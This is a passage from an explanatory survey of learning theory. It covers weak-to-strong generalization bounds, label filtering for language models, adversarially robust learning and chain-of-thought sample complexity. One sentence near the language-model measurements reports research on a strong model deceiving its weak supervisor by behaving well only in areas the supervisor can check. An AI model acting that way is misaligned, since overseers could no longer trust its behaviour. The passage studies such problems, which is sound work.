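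The gain depends on the truth lying in the fast direction. If the target were (0, 1) and the teacher (0.3, 0.9), the teacher's loss would again be 0.10, but the student's loss at t = 7 would be about 0.97, and no stopping time would beat the teacher. The theorems assume that the target lies entirely in fast directions. Given that, the harder step is to prove that most of the teacher's error lies in slow ones. Medvedev and colleagues do this by bounding how much the teacher's few units mix the two kinds of direction. If at least a share κ of the teacher's loss L is in slow directions, then

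student's loss ≤ [1 − κ(1 − λ²t²)] L + e^(−μt)/(2 − e^(−μt)),

where λ is the highest speed among the slow directions and μ the lowest speed among the fast ones. In the example κ is 0.9, and at t = 7 the bound is 0.0109, close to the actual loss of 0.0106.

### How large the gain is

For linear units, Medvedev and colleagues proved that when the teacher's loss is L, the student's loss can be of order L², up to logarithmic factors. The inputs in this theorem vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. For ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, their result covers targets that are even polynomials, possibly with a linear part added. For these targets, the ratio of the student's loss to the teacher's falls to zero as the teacher grows. The student's loss is of order L^1.49 under the further assumption of universality, which means that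 replacing the features with Gaussian ones would leave the expected loss unchanged.

PGR is a coarse measure here. It approaches 1 in both cases, as it does whenever the student's loss shrinks faster than the teacher's, whether the exponent is 1.1 or 2.

Simulations gave larger exponents than the ReLU theorem. With 32 input dimensions, 16,384 student units and teachers of 16 to 256 units, the fitted exponent was 1.85. A separate simulation of linear networks, with an infinitely wide student, gave 2.03. In both, the researchers picked the best stopping time by comparing the student with the ground truth, which a real supervisor could not do.

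### Why the gain cannot be larger

The quadratic gain is also the largest possible in this setting. The proof requires only that the training method produce shrinkage-optimal predictors, meaning that scaling a predictor down toward zero cannot improve its fit to its training target. The teacher is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the truth because training selected the best fit from a set that included the teacher's scaled-down versions. The early-stopped student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the teacher because each of its components lies between zero and the teacher's, so scaling them down moves them further from the teacher's.

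Predictors can be treated as points, with squared distance as the loss between them. The target f is at distance 1 from zero, and the teacher g has loss L.

1. Shrinkage-optimality means that the student lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to g. This ball has its centre at g/2 and radius ‖g‖/2.
2. The teacher is the closest point to f that its features can reach, so the lines from g to zero and from g to f meet at a right angle. By Pythagoras, ‖g‖² = 1 − L, and the right angle also gives ⟨f, g⟩ = ‖g‖².
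3. The squared distance from f to the ball's centre is 1 − ⟨f, g⟩ + ‖g‖²/4 = (1 + 3L)/4.
4. The student can get no closer to f than this distance minus the radius. Squaring the difference gives

student's loss ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²/4 ≥ ¾L².

If a shrinkage-optimal teacher is not the best fit on its features, this floor only rises. Teacher losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give floors of 0.009, 0.19 and 0.65. The student's loss of 0.011 in the two-direction example is therefore close to the best possible. A teacher that has barely learned anything cannot produce a good student.

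The bound holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. Chains of students, each learning from the one before, can do slightly better, but no student can have a larger norm than its own teacher, so every student's norm is at most √(1 − L). The loss is therefore at least (1 − √(1 − L))², however long the chain. For the same three teachers, this lower bound is 0.003, 0.09 and 0.47.

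Medvedev and colleagues stress that a student need not be shrinkage-optimal if it starts from pretrained output weights instead of zero. In the extreme case, the student is already better than its teacher before training begins, like a Chinese speaker being taught to pronounce Chinese names by someone who doesn't speak Chinese. GPT-4 started from pretrained weights, so the bound does not directly cover the experiment that prompted the theory. The paper proves that size alone can produce the effect, but it leaves open how much of GPT-4's gain came from size.

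The bound also doesn't carry over from squared loss to classification accuracy. Wu and Sahai proved that a student can become almost perfectly accurate even when its teacher's labels are close to random guesses, if the student has enough weakly labelled examples and its features emphasize the true signal more strongly than the teacher's do. The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on the sign of the student's output. If the true labels are +1 and −1, a student that outputs 0.01 and −0.01 is always right, yet its squared loss is 0.98.

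### Errors the student cannot correct

At Srebro's suggestion, Oliveira and Paquette calculated the losses for every stopping time in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026). For ReLU networks, they raised the exponent from 1.49 to 2 for targets made of a single spherical harmonic, again under a universality assumption. Spherical harmonics are the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere, and their degree corresponds to frequency. The student learns low degrees first. In d dimensions, a teacher needs more than about dᵏ units to learn a target of degree k. The student must train long enough to learn degree k, but stop before it reaches the degrees at the edge of the teacher's capacity, where the teacher's errors are concentrated.

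Targets with several components can make good timing impossible. In one example, the target is mostly of degree 2 with a tiny part of degree 4, and the teacher has d⁵ units, enough to learn both. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 errors. The student's best possible loss is of order L^(5/3), where L is the teacher's loss. Ignoring constants, a teacher loss of 10⁻⁶ would give a student loss of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻¹².

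With only d³ units, the teacher cannot represent the degree-4 part, and its labels carry almost no information about it. Oliveira and Paquette showed that early stopping then improves the loss by at most a constant factor. Early stopping can remove errors the teacher added, but it cannot recover what the teacher left out. In the two-direction picture, if the target is (0.8, 0.6) and the teacher is (0.8, 0), a student that starts from zero never moves in the second direction, so its loss cannot fall below the teacher's 0.36.

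A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. The teacher (0.9, 0.3) in the first example has the same loss as a teacher at (0.68, 0), but at t = 7 the student's loss is 0.011 with the first teacher and 0.10 with the second. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies this problem for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which includes early stopping from zero. In one of its examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's loss is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

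They also proved that unlabelled data cannot always reveal whether a student has improved. They constructed two situations with identical inputs, teachers and students but different true labels. Learning from a given teacher helps in one situation and hurts in the other, so a supervisor needs at least some true labels to tell which situation applies.

### Gains without early stopping

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) obtained gains from students that train to the end. In their first model, the teacher and student are linear regressions of the same size, and both use the minimum-norm solution. The student sees fewer teacher-labelled examples than it has parameters, so it can reproduce only part of the teacher. On average, it retains more of the teacher in directions where the inputs vary strongly.

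This helps only if the directions differ enough in variance. If the variances are all equal, the student loses the teacher's correct signal and its error at the same rate, so it does not improve on the teacher. If the variances fall off as a power of their rank with an exponent between 1 and 2, and the original labels are noisy, the student outperforms its teacher when the number of examples is any fixed fraction of the number of parameters. For somewhat steeper decay, that fraction must exceed a threshold. Once there are as many examples as parameters, the student is an exact copy of the teacher.

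They then applied the idea to the linear random feature model of Medvedev and colleagues. A student with more units than its teacher could outperform it when examples were scarce or the student's own width was limited. With plenty of both, the student copied its teacher. Neither early stopping nor a larger student is therefore necessary. The student improves on its teacher only if some restriction, such as early stopping, filters out more of the teacher's error than of the truth. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar pattern in language models, where Busbridge and colleagues found in 2025 that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the advantage of even a much larger student.

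### When groups are unevenly represented

A student may outperform its teacher on average but not on a small group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers and students whose training data contain different shares of a minority group. Both models have pretrained features, and training changes only the final layer.

In the simplest case of their theory, the two models represent group membership in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of teacher-labelled data. On a test population with equal groups, the errors are proportional to

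teacher: p + (0.5 − a)²R, student: 1 + (b − a)²R.

Here a and b are the minority's shares of the teacher's and the student's training data, and R measures how far apart the groups are. The number p is at least 2 and is larger if the teacher represents the groups in a more complicated way. If p = 2, R = 20 and the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if the minority also makes up 40% of the student's data. If the minority makes up only 10%, the student's error is 2.8, and no amount of extra teacher-labelled data will bring it below the teacher's.

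The same formula implies that balancing the student's data can reduce its gain over the teacher if the teacher learned from unbalanced data. The researchers found this on four image datasets, including one of faces whose age and gender labels are correlated. When both models learned from unbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets, but it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. The same held for accuracy on the worst-served group in the three datasets where that group was clearly defined.

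In the face data, the minority consists of people whose combination of age and gender is rare in the training set, so these groups are not quite the protected groups of equalized odds. Higher accuracy for the minority doesn't guarantee equal error rates for men and women. But the result shows that a student may not correct its teacher's errors equally well for everyone.

### Measurements in language models

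*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compares language models that learned from a random selection of the weak teacher's labels with ones that learned from a filtered selection. The filter is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each label is correct. It needs true labels from a related dataset, or from a separate part of the same one, so the method does not rely on the weak teacher alone. The table gives some of the paper's accuracy scores in percent and the PGRs calculated from them.

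| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels | PGR, unfiltered | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 83% | 99% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 94% | 97% |
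| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% | 50% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% | 113% |

The first row shows how misleading PGR can be for a pretrained student. Before any training, the student's score of 73.8% already corresponds to a PGR of 81%, and training on the unfiltered labels raised that only to 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead report a measure that counts only improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, the unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the benefit of true labels, and the filtered ones 96%.

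The chess results are better evidence of learning from the teacher, because the students could solve none of the puzzles beforehand. Their PGR varies widely, from 38% to 113%. A value above 100% is possible because training on the true labels is not a strict upper limit. The filter favoured easier puzzles, and some moves that the dataset marks as wrong are strong. In a chain of Qwen3 models with filtering at each step, the final student reached 48.2%, versus 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. The limit on chains doesn't apply here, because the students are pretrained and the filter adds information from true labels.

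All these measurements require correct answers to the test questions. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Medvedev and colleagues cite, raises the concern that a strong model may deceive its weak supervisor by behaving well only in areas the supervisor knows. Tests confined to those areas would not reveal the problem. The random feature theorems do not address it, because they assume the teacher labels the same kinds of input the student later faces.

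## When correct answers are not enough: reasoning steps and adversarial inputs

A weak teacher's labels are often wrong, but training can also fail when every label is right. Srebro and his co-authors have analysed two such cases. In adversarial robustness, an attacker can change inputs after training, and a predictor that fits the training examples may fail on changed versions of new ones. In multi-step reasoning, correct answers may contain enough information to identify the right predictor, but no fast algorithm can find it unless the training data includes the reasoning steps.

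### Inputs that an attacker can change

Let U(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker can turn x, such as all images that differ from x by at most a set amount in each pixel. The robust loss of a predictor h is

Pr(h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x)),

so a prediction counts as correct only if it holds for every allowed change. Suppose the inputs are −1, which is negative, and 1, which is positive, and the attacker can shift either by 0.5. A predictor with its threshold at 0.9 labels both correctly. But the attacker can move 1 to 0.5, so if the two inputs are equally common, the robust loss is 50%. A threshold at 0 has a robust loss of zero.

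The usual approach is to pick the predictor in some class with the lowest robust loss on the training examples. With ordinary loss, this method works for every class of finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that with robust loss it can fail even when the VC dimension is 1 and some predictor in the class has zero robust loss. For some such classes, every proper learner, meaning one that must output a predictor from the class, fails no matter how many training examples it has.

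The proof uses predictors that are correct on the original points but wrong on some changed versions of them. It starts with 300 positive points whose sets of possible changes do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these points, the class has one predictor that labels everything positive except one changed version of each chosen point. No two predictors label the same input negative, so the class cannot produce all four possible labelings of any two inputs.

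Suppose that only 200 of the 300 points ever occur. One predictor has all its flaws on the other 100 points, so its robust loss is zero. But a learner that has seen 100 examples cannot tell which of the remaining points occur. Any predictor it picks has 100 flaws, and on average at least 50 fall on points that occur, so its average robust loss is at least 25%. Combining such constructions for every sample size gives a single class that no proper learner can robustly learn.

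This failure occurs because the learner must choose a predictor from the class. Labelling every point positive would be perfectly robust, but no predictor in the class does that. A majority vote of any three predictors in the class does label every point positive, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner, which may output a predictor from outside the class, can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension against any attacker. Their learner fits predictors to many small subsets of the training data, requiring each predictor to be robust on its own subset. It then combines them by boosting, which adds predictors one at a time and gives more weight to the changed examples that earlier ones got wrong. It stops when the predictors' majority vote is correct on every allowed change to every training example. A small number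 of training examples determines the vote, which limits overfitting.

Ignoring logarithms, the learner needs on the order of d·d*/ε examples to reach a robust loss of ε. Here d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of inputs and predictors. For linear predictors d* is proportional to d, but in general it is only guaranteed to be below 2^(d+1). If d = 10, d·d* is around 100 for linear predictors, ignoring constants, and could be around 20,000 for other classes. With 1,000 examples and d = 10, the learner would have to fit on the order of 10³⁰ subsets, so the theorem shows that robust learning is possible but does not give a practical method. It also leaves open whether proper learning fails for any class of realistic neural networks.

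Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. For example, if the attacker can turn any input into any other, only a constant prediction can be robust. A single example then shows which constant to choose, even if the class contains every possible predictor. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) defined a new dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible for a given class and attacker. The number of examples needed is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed a learner whose expected robust loss with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times the best any learner can guarantee with n.

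That learner must know what the attacker can do to every input. Like adversarial training in practice, the 2019 learner uses only the possible changes to its training examples, and the 2022 paper proved that this can be too little. In one example, there are many pairs of points, each with one positive point, one negative point and a midpoint between them. Every predictor in the class labels the pairs correctly, but the predictors differ on the midpoints. In each pair, a coin toss decides which one of the two points the attacker can move to the midpoint, so the midpoint should get that point's label.

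A learner that knows the attacker's options needs no training examples. If there are 3m pairs and a learner sees the options only for m training examples, it has to guess on at least two thirds of the midpoints. Half of these guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess causes an error on one of the two points in the pair, so the learner's average robust loss is at least 1/6. Correct labels do not supply the information about the attacker that this learner lacks.

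### Learning from answers or from steps

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025), which Srebro co-authored, studies models that reason in steps. It represents a language model as a next-token function, which maps a string of tokens to one further token. Starting from the input, the model applies the same function T times, appending each new token to the string. The last token is the answer, and the generated tokens before it are the chain of thought. The function is deterministic, whereas real language models usually draw each token at random.

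The learner sees either inputs with their final answers or inputs with all T tokens. In both cases, it must then predict the final answer for new inputs.

Suppose the tokens are bits and the class of possible next-token functions has VC dimension D. A learner that sees every step of m chains, each with T steps, has mT strings and the correct next token for each. The class can label these strings in at most about (mT)^D ways. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count, so it depends on T only through D·log T. If the learner sees only the final answers, each input could have led to any of about 2^T intermediate strings, and the same calculation gives D·T.

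For some classes, the need for more answers is unavoidable. Joshi and colleagues constructed classes for which any learner given fewer than DT/2 answers has, for some target, at least an 80% chance of having an error of at least 25%. More computation would not help, because the answers do not contain the necessary information.

Later work sharpened both bounds. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the number of examples need not depend on T when the learner sees all the steps. If it sees only the answers, the number can grow with T at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Li (2026) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that even learning to reproduce the whole chain exactly takes no more examples than the standard bound for learning a single step.

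For linear thresholds, the obstacle is instead that learning from the answers takes too much computation time. A linear threshold computes a weighted sum of the last d bits and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a cutoff. There are at most about 2^(d²) such functions, so on the order of d² answers provide enough information, however long the chain. For d = 100, that is about 10,000 answers, ignoring constants, compared with about 100 full chains by the bound of Hanneke and colleagues.

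A function of two bits shows why. Suppose the older bit has weight u, the newer bit has weight v, the cutoff is c, and the input is 1, 0. If the learner sees the steps 1 and then 0, the first tells it that u ≥ c and the second that v < c. If it sees only the final 0, then either u ≥ c and v < c, or u < c and 0 < c. With T steps, each example has 2^(T−1) such cases, or 524,288 for T = 20. If the learner sees every step, it has a single list of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time.

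Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn iterated linear thresholds from answers alone, assuming that certain shallow circuits of threshold units are hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard cryptographic ones, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. They showed that one threshold function, applied repeatedly, can simulate such a circuit, so a fast learner for the function would also learn the circuit. The result is worst-case, meaning that every fast algorithm fails for some target and input distribution, but typical tasks may be easier.

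In that simulation, the number of weights grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) removed the dependence on depth in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. For a circuit with 100 inputs, 100 units and a depth of 10, the earlier bound is more than 10²² weights, while the new one is on the order of 20,000. Without the dependence on depth, proving that learning from answers is hard requires assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

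In the same construction, a single threshold unit applied repeatedly can carry out any polynomial-time computation, and a learner that sees the steps can learn that computation efficiently. In an experiment, Magen and colleagues trained one such unit on the internal activations of an image classifier, and it agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images.

A linear threshold reads only the last d bits, so a computation that needs more memory also needs more weights and more examples. Joshi and colleagues therefore constructed another class whose functions can look much further back along the chain. The number of examples needed to learn a program in this class depends mainly on the program's length, not its running time, and training on full chains still takes polynomial time. Attention, the mechanism by which transformers look up earlier tokens, arises naturally in this construction.

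### Correct steps from different sources

These results assume that all the steps come from one source, but training sets for language models often combine several. MathInstruct, for example, combines 13 sets of worked mathematics problems, with some solutions written in prose and others as programs. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026), another paper Srebro co-wrote, studies sources that always reach the same correct answer but by different steps. Each source would be easy to learn from if it gave its steps for every question.

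They proved that combining just two sources can remove the benefit of seeing reasoning steps, even if the learner knows which source wrote each chain. In their construction, the first source explains only questions with the answer 0, and its steps are trivial whenever the answer is 0. The second source does the same for the answer 1. The learner could have written every chain itself from the answer, so the chains add no information.

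Learning is then as hard as it is without reasoning steps. No polynomial-time algorithm can reliably beat guessing by a fixed margin if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, or if certain simple pseudorandom generators exist.

The learner can still fit one predictor to each source and produce two candidate chains for a new question. One of them is very likely to be correct, but the learner cannot tell which. If a fast algorithm could learn which source explains which questions, the learner could choose the correct chain. Learning is sometimes possible even without such an algorithm. The paper shows this with noisy parities, where the answer is whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, and some labels are wrong. In this case, the steps can reveal the target even if the learner cannot predict the source.

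Learning can also be hard when a randomly chosen source explains each question and the chains of reasoning aren't labelled by source. The proof requires the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem, though two are conjectured to be enough to make learning hard. If the chains were sorted by source, the learner could avoid this difficulty by training on those from a single source. With k sources, this would require about k times as many chains in total. This gives a theoretical reason to filter training data for style as well as correctness, but a worst-case result cannot show how much filtering real data needs.

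Learning becomes efficient again when the learner can choose which questions to have explained. The learner starts with many questions and their answers. In each round it picks a batch, and one source explains the whole batch. The learner does not choose the source, which an adversary may change each round. Boosting then combines the predictors from all the rounds, as in the robust learner of 2019.

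The batch size does not depend on the target error. For linear thresholds with d = 100, it is at most on the order of 10,000 questions. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many answers, but only slightly more rounds of explanation. Joshi and colleagues assume the sources are deterministic, but they argue that random sources raise the same difficulties and that their algorithm can be extended to handle them.

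### When the model learns the steps imperfectly

All these guarantees assume that the training steps contain no errors and that some function in the class reproduces them exactly. A model that has learned a step only approximately can go wrong when it repeats the step many times. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns to imitate K steps of gradient descent on regression problems and then continues past K steps.

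In high dimensions, the model learns the exact rule if the number of training problems times K − 1 exceeds both D and D²/L, where D is the dimension and L is the number of data points in each problem. With D = 96 and L = 60, it needs 154 training problems if K = 2, but only 39 if K = 5. With less training, the error may stay bounded as the model takes more steps, grow quadratically because errors accumulate, or grow exponentially because each step magnifies earlier errors. When each problem has few data points, adding step supervision can increase the long-run error before the model learns the correct rule.

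### Absorbing the steps into the weights

Writing out every step also makes a model slow to answer. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which Srebro co-authored, studies transformers that first learn with written steps and then learn to answer without them. The researchers removed the steps from the training data one at a time until only the question and answer remained. They call the result internalization.

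One task was to sum as many as 25 numbers modulo n, with the running totals as steps. Training on answers alone failed, but training on all the steps succeeded, including on unfamiliar inputs, whose numbers were drawn differently. After internalization, models with only four layers often answered directly with more than 95% accuracy on familiar kinds of input. They succeeded much less often on unfamiliar ones, and in the runs the paper plots, accuracy on these inputs fell progressively as training removed more steps.

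Wider networks helped more than deeper ones, and even a single layer could be enough, so the models do not seem to carry out the old steps one layer at a time. The researchers suspect that a shallow model has to combine many numbers at once, which it may not learn reliably from uniformly random sequences. Prime values of n were also harder, and the models had more trouble with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16. A transformer can count modulo 15 with a smaller network by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 in parallel, but it cannot split a prime this way.

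Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that internalization can succeed exactly on the task of computing the parity of an unknown subset of d bits. The steps are the running parities, so if the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 1, the steps are 1, 0 and 1. Each step depends only on the previous step and one new bit. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns these steps, then learns to compute the parity directly as training removes them. It needs on the order of d³ examples per phase, up to logarithmic factors. Learning parities from answers alone is hard for methods that rely on averages over the data, a restriction often used to model gradient-based training.

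The final model is correct on every possible input, unlike the models in the experiments. The authors attribute the difference mainly to the fixed parity function built into the theoretical model, which the experimental models had to learn.

They connect internalization to positive distribution shift, a framework that Medvedev and others introduced in 2026. In this framework, training on a different distribution makes it feasible to learn a target that is too hard to learn directly. In an experiment on noisy parities with 25 input bits, 12 of them relevant, direct training failed, but training on a mixture of examples with different numbers of intermediate hints succeeded, even when the test examples had no hints.
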